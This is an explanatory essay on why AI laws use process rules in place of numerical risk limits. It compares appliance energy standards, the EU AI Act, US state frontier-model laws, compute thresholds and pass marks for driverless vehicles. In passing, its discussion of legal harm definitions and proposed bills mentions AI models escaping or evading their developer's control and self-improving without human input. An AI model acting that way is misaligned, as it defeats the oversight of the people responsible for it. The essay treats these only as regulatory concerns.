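# Why most AI regulations are qualitative, and what stands in the way of quantitative risk thresholds

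## What is a numerical limit, and what do AI rules have in its place?

AI regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and official guidance that govern how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Most of it is qualitative. Developers must assess risks, keep records, test their systems and take suitable precautions, or respect principles such as fairness, but the rules don't specify how much risk, or what error rate, is too much. A quantitative risk threshold would set a numerical limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, and some researchers have proposed them for AI.

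US law caps the electricity that a new refrigerator may use in a year, and this cap is a clear example of a complete numerical limit. *Energy and water conservation standards and their compliance dates*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), has a formula for each type of appliance. For an ordinary refrigerator with the freezer on top, automatic defrost and no icemaker, the maximum in kilowatt-hours (kWh) is 8.07 times the adjusted volume in cubic feet, plus 233.7. A model with an adjusted volume of 20 cubic feet may use up to 395 kWh a year. A stricter formula lowers that to 336 kWh for models made from the end of January 2030.

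A figure in kilowatt-hours means little without a set method for measuring it. Under the test procedure, which FindLaw reproduces, technicians run the refrigerator at 90 °F with its doors shut, to approximate a 72 °F room where people keep opening the door. They multiply the energy it uses in a standard cycle by 365. To prevent cheating, any feature that saves energy only when the doors have stayed shut for a long time must not operate during the test. The 90 °F condition is a convention, and it works because every manufacturer has to use it.

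A manufacturer whose product exceeds the limit can be fined. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Order* (2025) against the appliance maker Galanz concerned a compact refrigerator with a limit of 387 kWh a year. The department tested four units and measured 462, 530, 535 and 520 kWh. Galanz denied the findings but settled in December 2024 and paid $25,312,725, the largest penalty in the programme's history according to the National Law Review. Each refrigerator sold counts as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $575, so the total implies at least 44,000 sales. Manufacturers cannot avoid penalties by skipping the test, because the department's *Civil Penalties for Energy Conservation Standards Program Violations* (2024) treats a failure to test by the set procedure as akin to exceeding the limit.

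The refrigerator rule has four parts: a quantity (energy use per year), a test procedure, a value that the product may not exceed, and a consequence for exceeding it. A rule with all four is a numerical limit in the full sense. The parts depend on each other. Galanz could have measured its refrigerators in a cold room and reported a lower figure if there were no common test procedure. And if the rule didn't set a maximum value, a figure of 530 kWh couldn't show whether a refrigerator complied.

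### Process rules and principles

The EU AI Act's rule on managing the risks of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions, is typical of AI law. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, the provider of such a system must set up a risk management system, document it and keep it up to date throughout the product's life. The provider must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against them. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

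Article 9 lacks most of the four parts. It names no quantity, and a risk to fundamental rights has no obvious unit. It requires testing but sets no procedure that all providers must follow. Instead of giving a value, it uses the word "acceptable" without specifying who judges what is acceptable. It comes closest to a numerical limit where it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose. But the provider picks these numbers, and an authority that found them too lenient would have to argue about the meaning of "appropriate", whereas an energy inspector can point to a table. The Act does provide a consequence in its chapter on penalties, but the penalties are for a missing or inadequate process, and no measured result triggers them automatically.

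*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. This is like requiring energy labels on appliances without setting a maximum energy use. The label helps the buyer, but does not in itself prevent the sale of a poor product.

Article 9 is a *process rule*, which requires steps and a record of them but doesn't fix the result. A *principle* is looser. It names a value, such as fairness or transparency, and leaves both the steps and the result to the developer. A *metric* is a quantity that anyone can compute by the same defined method, such as the share of wrong answers on a fixed test. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, as defined in *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier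 AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that general business standards use the word more broadly, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, good or bad. Safety standards limit it to harm. Every risk under the Act's definition includes a probability, so it is a little odd that the Act requires providers to reduce risk to an acceptable level without setting a probability that would be too high.

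Process rules are a legitimate kind of rule, and refrigerator regulation has many of them. Manufacturers must file a report every year certifying that each model complies, and the department can fine them for each day a report is missing. It generally asks for less than the maximum fine, because a missing report does not mean that the refrigerator wastes electricity. These reports support a numerical limit on energy use, whereas most of the paperwork in AI law has no such limit to support.

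The comparison with refrigerators comes from *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), by Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, three researchers at IBM. They found that the AI rules governments and standards bodies were then proposing were "primarily qualitative", requiring developers to follow various processes and document them. In mature technologies, they observed, regulators combine such requirements with quantitative ones. In a footnote, they added that the AI rules did not rule out measurement, but required no specific quantitative evaluation and set no target values.

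Why not? Piorkowski and colleagues wrote that the qualitative approach was "consistent with the lack of consensus" on what a quantitative assessment should include. That is a cautious phrase, and it should stay cautious, since they offered no evidence about what lawmakers had in mind. They did think that both regulators and companies would welcome rules of the form "measure these things and keep the results within these ranges", because a company could then tell whether it complied. They also did not suppose that one value must fit every use. A safe speed depends on the road, and a business can put up with a less accurate fraud detector where fraud costs it less. (The refrigerator formulas make the same sort of allowance, for size and type.)

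Their observation describes 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Lawmakers have since put some numbers into AI law, but the rules on how to evaluate a system have changed much less. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) compared the AI Act with the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and with guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. They found that in each case regulators call for evaluation without defining the benchmarks, metrics or methods. These three regimes don't represent all AI regulation, but *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) contains a similar complaint, that evaluation metrics are frequently absent from discussions of AI policy.

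El Filali and Bedar also give a somewhat different reason: they think regulators avoid detail deliberately, because evaluation is technical and changes quickly, so a detailed rule would be fragile and soon obsolete. If regulators are only waiting for agreement on metrics, as in the IBM explanation, they should set numerical limits as the science settles. But if they are avoiding detail because the technology keeps changing, they might continue to do so even after researchers agree on how to measure today's systems.

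### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Much of the debate over frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, is about thresholds, but people use that word for quite different things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. The types can be put in order, with each one closer to actual harm than the last and harder to measure.

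The *compute threshold* is at the bottom. It is an amount of computation used in training above which a model falls under extra duties. The EU's figure is 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of the training run. This figure is a default, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the EU regulator may also consider other measures, including the number of users and scores on capability tests. Computation is a useful measure because a developer can count it fairly easily and forecast it before training starts, but its connection to harm is indirect. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, but the count doesn't show what a particular model does or who uses it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that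 deserve a closer look.

The EU's figure of 10^25 operations also has a different effect from the refrigerator limit. A refrigerator over its limit cannot lawfully go on sale, whereas a model over the EU's figure can, provided that the company behind it follows process rules that require it to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A *capability threshold* describes an ability, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures if a model has it. The developer needs a working model and a set of tests to check for the ability, so the result comes later and is less certain than a count of training operations. But it is more informative, since a model that cannot help with a weapon poses little risk of that kind, however much computation went into it. Capability is still a stand-in for risk, because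 harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared its defences.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues offer a template for cybercrime: a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals use it to do economic damage of size X. This corresponds to the aviation rule that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Choosing X and Y is easier than finding out whether a given model exceeds Y, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the estimate has to come from modelling and expert judgement. The threshold also has to define which harms count. One that counted only harm within twelve months of release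 would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

Ideally, a regulator or company would derive the capability threshold from the risk threshold. It would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then draw up a *risk model*, an explicit map of the steps from a capability to a harm, and use it to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would be the capability threshold, and reaching it would trigger safety measures. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach, but they add that as long as risk estimates are unreliable, they should inform decisions about a model rather than determine them.

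Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI developers still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but leave out much of what determines how likely it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the safety policies that AI companies publish, gave one company's policy a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The policy ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and spoke of bringing risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. Article 9 relies on the same two adjectives. Releasing a model always means accepting some chance of harm, so, as the assessment points out, the company has a risk tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

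To set a numerical limit, someone has to decide what to measure, and researchers do not agree on a metric even for something as familiar as fairness. They also need to know how well the available tests measure it and whether a second laboratory would get the same result. Then they have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened yet. Even with a good estimate, there is still the question of how much risk is acceptable and who has the standing to decide. Companies may also benefit from vague rules. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they know its size, and that a threshold set in advance takes this freedom away. But such a threshold also gives companies a new reason to make the estimate come out low.

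## Which numbers do AI laws contain, and what are they for?

AI laws contain many numbers, which determine who must follow a law, which harms it covers, how fast a company must act and how much it may have to pay. California's law on frontier models, for example, includes figures for training computation, company revenue, casualties and property damage, as well as time limits that range from 24 hours to a year. As of December 2026, no number in this law or the other main AI laws limits how likely a harm may be.

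### The main rules and their status

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. A system's level depends on lists of uses and practices. Software for sorting CVs is high-risk because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and it stays high-risk however often it misjudges applicants. The unacceptable level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

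High-risk systems must meet Article 9's standard of "acceptable" remaining risk. Article 15 is just as open-ended, requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy". It also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests the drafters knew that "appropriate" would have to be measured somehow.

Companies do not have to comply with either article yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry federation. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator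 AKOS, describes the main changes as new deadlines, clearer powers for supervisory authorities and some added legal mechanisms, with the same basic approach. So the EU has given companies more time to reach an acceptable level of risk but has not specified that level.

European product law often sets a general requirement and leaves the technical detail, where one might expect to find numbers, to a *harmonised standard*. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, meaning how a provider assigns responsibilities, keeps records, and organises its testing and corrections. Both the standard and the legal rule it supports are about process, so a provider that follows the standard must still choose its own acceptable error rate.

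NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets organisations choose metrics that suit their systems. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so it sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

The binding American rules on frontier models come from three states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act share its core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and enforcement begins in January 2027. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier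 AI*.

All three states require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents. Illinois is the first to add a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate engrossed, the auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements and on the quality of its internal controls, but does not compare the model with a permitted level of risk.

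South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. A government decree applies the Act's safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further criteria. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

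The table groups the main numbers in these laws by purpose. It has no column for the NIST framework because the framework would have no entries.

| What the number does | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides who must comply | 10^25 training operations | 10^26 training operations; over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | 10^26 training operations |
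| Defines which harms count | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |
| Sets a time limit | 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident | 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) to report a critical incident; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | At least a year before fines begin |
| Sets a maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation (California); $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (New York, Illinois) | 30 million won |
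| Limits the risk | None | None | None |

The reporting deadlines are the most complete numerical limits in the table. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident after determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If it misses the deadline, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The rule has all four parts of the refrigerator limit, but it limits only how long the developer takes to report. A model could be involved in any number of incidents without breaching this rule, as long as its developer reported each one in time.

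The fines are small compared with the refrigerator penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York originally planned maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A "large frontier developer" has, by definition, more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Galanz paid 25 times as much over compact refrigerators, though the comparison is loose because its penalty covered tens of thousands of units and an AI developer could also commit more than one violation. The EU's fines, which are set as percentages of turnover, could be far larger.

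### What fills the last row

The laws describe risk with adjectives instead of setting a limit on it. The EU uses "acceptable", and the states refer to "foreseeable and material" risks. New York came closest to setting a limit. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This limit was qualitative, so a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The amended Act replaces it with duties to publish and report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked the general turn towards transparency to the controversy over SB 1047, a more demanding Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

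The state laws require thresholds but let companies choose them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer must comply with that framework. A numerical limit would therefore be legally binding only on a company that wrote one into its framework, such as a commitment not to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. In New York, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company ignored its limit. The company could revise the limit if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

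This arrangement is deliberate, and there is a reasonable argument for it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench a bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design and disclose their own risk practices, and the state checks their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, sees signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, with similar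 bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

If the argument is right, the last row of the table is empty because the laws are at an early stage, and the reports that companies now have to file could one day provide the data needed to set a number. But the reports will only help if they can be compared on a single scale, and that may not be possible because each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests.

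These general laws set no risk limit, but regulators have set numerical pass marks for some specific AI products, and China has them for tests of what chatbots write.

### How a compute threshold works

A language model contains *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

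training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the size of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family from 2024, would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Its provider must notify the Commission but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

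California does not count the same model as a frontier model, because its training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is about a third of the state's threshold of 10^26. The model would need about 42 trillion tokens of training text to cross that threshold. The two governments' thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and neither government has shown that danger begins at its threshold.

The count depends on some definitions. Many recent models pass each token through only part of the network, and the rule of thumb then uses only the parameters in that part. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token would need about 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below the EU's line even though it has more parameters in total than the first model. The three state laws add the computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other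 material modifications to that of the original run, so a developer cannot split the training into stages and count only the first.

President Biden's executive order on AI introduced the first such threshold in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then SB 1047 had adopted the figure of 10^26 and, in its final version, added a training cost of more than $100 million. After SB 1047 was vetoed, the figure reappeared in SB 53. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* why computation appeals to lawmakers. It is easy to count and forecast, no developer can train a model without it, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. The amounts used at the frontier also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

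SB 53 includes similar reasons. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible for deciding who has to file a report, but they concern how convenient a measure is to use, and a measure could meet all of them while having little to do with danger.

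The revenue threshold is even further removed from what a model can do, since it measures only the company's income. Under SB 53, a developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information and report critical incidents, but it need not write a framework. In the bill's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

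The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk, and a dangerous model can stay under a computation threshold in at least three ways. One, mentioned by Pistillo and colleagues, is through better algorithms, which reduce the computation that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations now would take 0.9 × 10^25 in two years, which is below the EU's threshold. The ability would be just as dangerous, and more developers could afford it.

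*Distillation* has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the computation. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The definition in the state laws does not mention the computation used to train the large model.

Thresholds on training computation also leave out the computation a model uses when it runs. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, try many solutions, or work as one of a team of agents. None of this adds to the training total, so the same model can be much more capable when someone spends more on running it.

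Fixed compute thresholds will also cover more and more ordinary models as chips get cheaper, and the law will make their developers do work that the risk doesn't justify. Pistillo and colleagues, who like Koessler and colleagues see compute thresholds only as a first filter, therefore want a mechanism for updating them. In the EU, the Commission can change the figure through secondary legislation. California had planned to let its attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed this power, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53. They replaced it with the yearly recommendations, which leave any change to the legislature.

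The compute threshold seems defensible as a filter, because a rough count of compute is enough to separate a few dozen models from many thousands. It would make a bad safety limit, because a model can be dangerous below the threshold or harmless above it.

### Why a harm definition is not a risk threshold

The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion look much more like a safety limit. They come from the three state laws' shared definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion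 or theft if a human had committed them; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and New York specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage.

These figures are conventions. SB 1047 had set the damage threshold at $500 million, and New York's original bill had set the number of casualties at 100. The findings at the start of SB 53 give no reason for setting the line at 50 casualties. That needn't matter much, since any line between a catastrophe and a lesser disaster will be somewhat arbitrary.

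But the definition puts a number on the severity of the harm and not on its likelihood. Imagine two models that could each help someone to kill 60 people, one with a 1 in 20 chance of doing so each year and the other with a 1 in 20 million chance. Both could contribute to a harm of the size described. Only the requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material" could separate them, and the laws don't specify where between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million a risk stops being material. The developer has to decide this first, and a court might have to decide it later.

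Nor do the figures rank models by how much harm they do. Suppose that a model contributed every month to an incident that killed 40 people. It would be responsible for a share in 480 deaths a year, and no single incident would reach the line. A second model has a one in a million chance each year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. On average, that is 0.001 deaths a year. The second model's potential harm is well over the line, though its risk may be too small to count as material. (The laws do not ignore smaller incidents altogether. If a developer loses control of a model and this causes even one injury, the developer must report it.)

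To turn the definition into a risk threshold, lawmakers would have to add a probability and decide whether it applies to each model, each year of use, or the industry as a whole. The aviation rule sets its limit per flight-hour. This choice affects how much total risk the law allows. For example, if the limit were 1 in 1,000 for each model and companies released 20 models a year that each just met it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year, assuming the risks were independent. A harm definition doesn't require a probability, which probably makes it easier to agree on.

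The missing probability matters little in the state laws, because the definition only determines which dangers developers' frameworks and reports must cover. A company can write a chapter on biological weapons without knowing the exact odds. The probability matters much more if the same definition determines whether a company may release a model.

### Proposals from autumn 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed using numbers in that way. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model was capable of causing at least $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from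 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the US Department of Commerce would examine the models periodically and report any such danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

The damage and death figures only mark where this power to block a release would begin. They don't define how much harm is acceptable, as TechSpot's joke that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently weren't a problem implies. The word "could" is a more serious difficulty, because many capable models could contribute to 51 deaths, given enough bad luck and a determined attacker. If any such possibility were enough, the government could block nearly all of them. If the possibility had to be substantial,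 then under the draft as TechSpot describes it, a judge would have to decide how substantial, with no number to apply. The judge would be setting a risk threshold one case at a time. Courts often do this with words like "reasonable", so it isn't absurd, but a developer could not tell in advance whether its model would pass.

California's government wants to go beyond transparency. On 18 November it released recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, instead of leaving this to the companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap the development and use of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model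 designs its own successor without human input. The summary says who would set the standards and the cap but gives no value for either. Still, the recommendations would move the power to choose a number from the companies to the state, and a common limit would hardly be possible without that shift. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

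California lawmakers introduced the first bills on 7 December. One of them, AB 1, would lower SB 53's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). The model with 400 billion parameters would then fall under California's law as well. Congress might override all of this with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though no one has formally introduced it (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). The draft would also require assessment by an independent third party, whereas the EU relies on the manufacturer's own declaration, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center.

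The other Californian bill, SB 27, comes closer to a numerical limit than any law in the table. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to recursive self-improvement. The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who supports the bill, says it would also require minimum spending on safety and security and a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

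A company can measure a share of computing power and an inspector can check it, although the two may well disagree over which computation counts as self-improvement. A cap on that share limits an activity, like a speed limit, which doesn't set an acceptable number of deaths. Regulators can choose a sensible speed limit because decades of accident records show roughly how deaths change with speed. The emergency services office would have no such records for self-improving AI, so it would have to choose its first caps largely by judgement.

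## Where have regulators set pass marks for AI systems?

Regulators have set numerical pass marks for automatic brakes, driverless vehicles, software that detects eye disease, and Chinese chatbots. These are exceptions to the observation by Piorkowski and colleagues that AI rules are "primarily qualitative". Some are much more binding than others, and one of the best-known figures is only a suggestion in a footnote.

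### Cars that brake and drive themselves

The standard most like the refrigerator limit is FMVSS 127, a US safety standard for automatic emergency braking. These systems use sensors and software to recognise an obstacle and stop the car if the driver doesn't. The text in the eCFR requires the brakes to come on automatically when a collision with the vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h. According to Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the standard, described its main test as stopping without hitting a vehicle in front at up to 62 mph (about 100 km/h). The system must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

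This test is easy to mark because the car either touches the one in front or doesn't. But manufacturers may never have to pass it in this form. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives them until September 2029, with an extra year for small producers. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration have since left carmakers "in limbo" about whether and when the rule will apply.

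The EU's rules for driverless vehicles have similar tests for particular manoeuvres and also give a figure for overall risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. At speeds up to 60 km/h, such a vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow down by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

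When another vehicle cuts in from the next lane, the limit comes from the physics of braking. The regulation uses the *time to collision*, which is the distance between the two vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The driverless vehicle must avoid a crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles and β is the strongest braking the driverless vehicle can use, which the regulation sets at 6 metres per second squared. The system has ρ = 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If the driverless vehicle is travelling 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) faster than the one cutting in, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. Under the regulation, a crash may be considered unavoidable if there is less warning than that. For a shuttle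 with standing passengers, who might fall if it braked hard, β drops to 2.4 metres per second squared and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds.

Anyone who accepts the assumptions about brakes and reaction times can work out the same threshold. A manufacturer may still use different values if it documents its own assumptions and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

The regulation defines "unreasonable risk", whereas the AI Act leaves "acceptable" undefined. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria for showing that it meets this standard. A footnote suggests 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation (one death in 10 million hours) as one possible criterion.

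To get a sense of this figure, imagine a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the number of a single type that the EU allowed companies to register each year under its scheme for small series. If each vehicle ran for ten hours a day, the fleet would cover about 5.5 million hours a year. At the suggested rate it would kill someone roughly every two years. (A company would therefore learn very slowly from its own fleet whether it was meeting the target.)

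This figure is about as close as AI regulation has come to a risk threshold, but it isn't binding. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calls it an example and lets manufacturers use other metrics, such as rates of injury or collision, or the energy of impacts. The figure comes from aggregated data on EU road accidents. The guidance acknowledges that these data don't show how well competent and careful drivers perform, which manufacturers should consider where they can under the regulation. A vehicle could therefore meet the target and still be more dangerous than a careful driver. The guidance suggests that manufacturers may want to tighten their criteria over time, and notes that the public is less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles.

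The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the footnote unchanged but added stricter rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path. The approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria instead of the manufacturer. Banning all such collisions is realistic at this speed because, under the braking assumptions above, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops within about 8 metres.

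The first global regulations for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, set no single performance figure. They require an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass and fail criteria. One of the two instruments, UN Regulation 185, is still a draft. The countries in the underlying agreement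 will adopt it automatically unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026).

Regulators don't necessarily abandon process rules as they learn more. The drafters of the global rules had ten years, plentiful accident records and the EU's figure to work from, and still preferred a safety case. The global rules were harder to write than the braking standard because driving includes far more situations than a list of tests could cover.

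### Eye disease and hiring

A medical test can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, so it needs two pass marks. One is for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and the other is for *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A test that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. The two marks don't have to be equal, since a patient with a missed case of eye disease may lose their sight, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment with a specialist.

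IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, had to meet goals set before its main trial produced any results. The goals covered sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). Staff at primary care clinics photographed the patients' eyes, and the software produced a result without a doctor's interpretation. Expert graders at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to establish who had the disease. IDx-DR exceeded both goals, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. The goals did not become a general limit for medical AI.

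New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias, and to publish the results. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool picks 60 of 200 male applicants and 42 of 200 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70.

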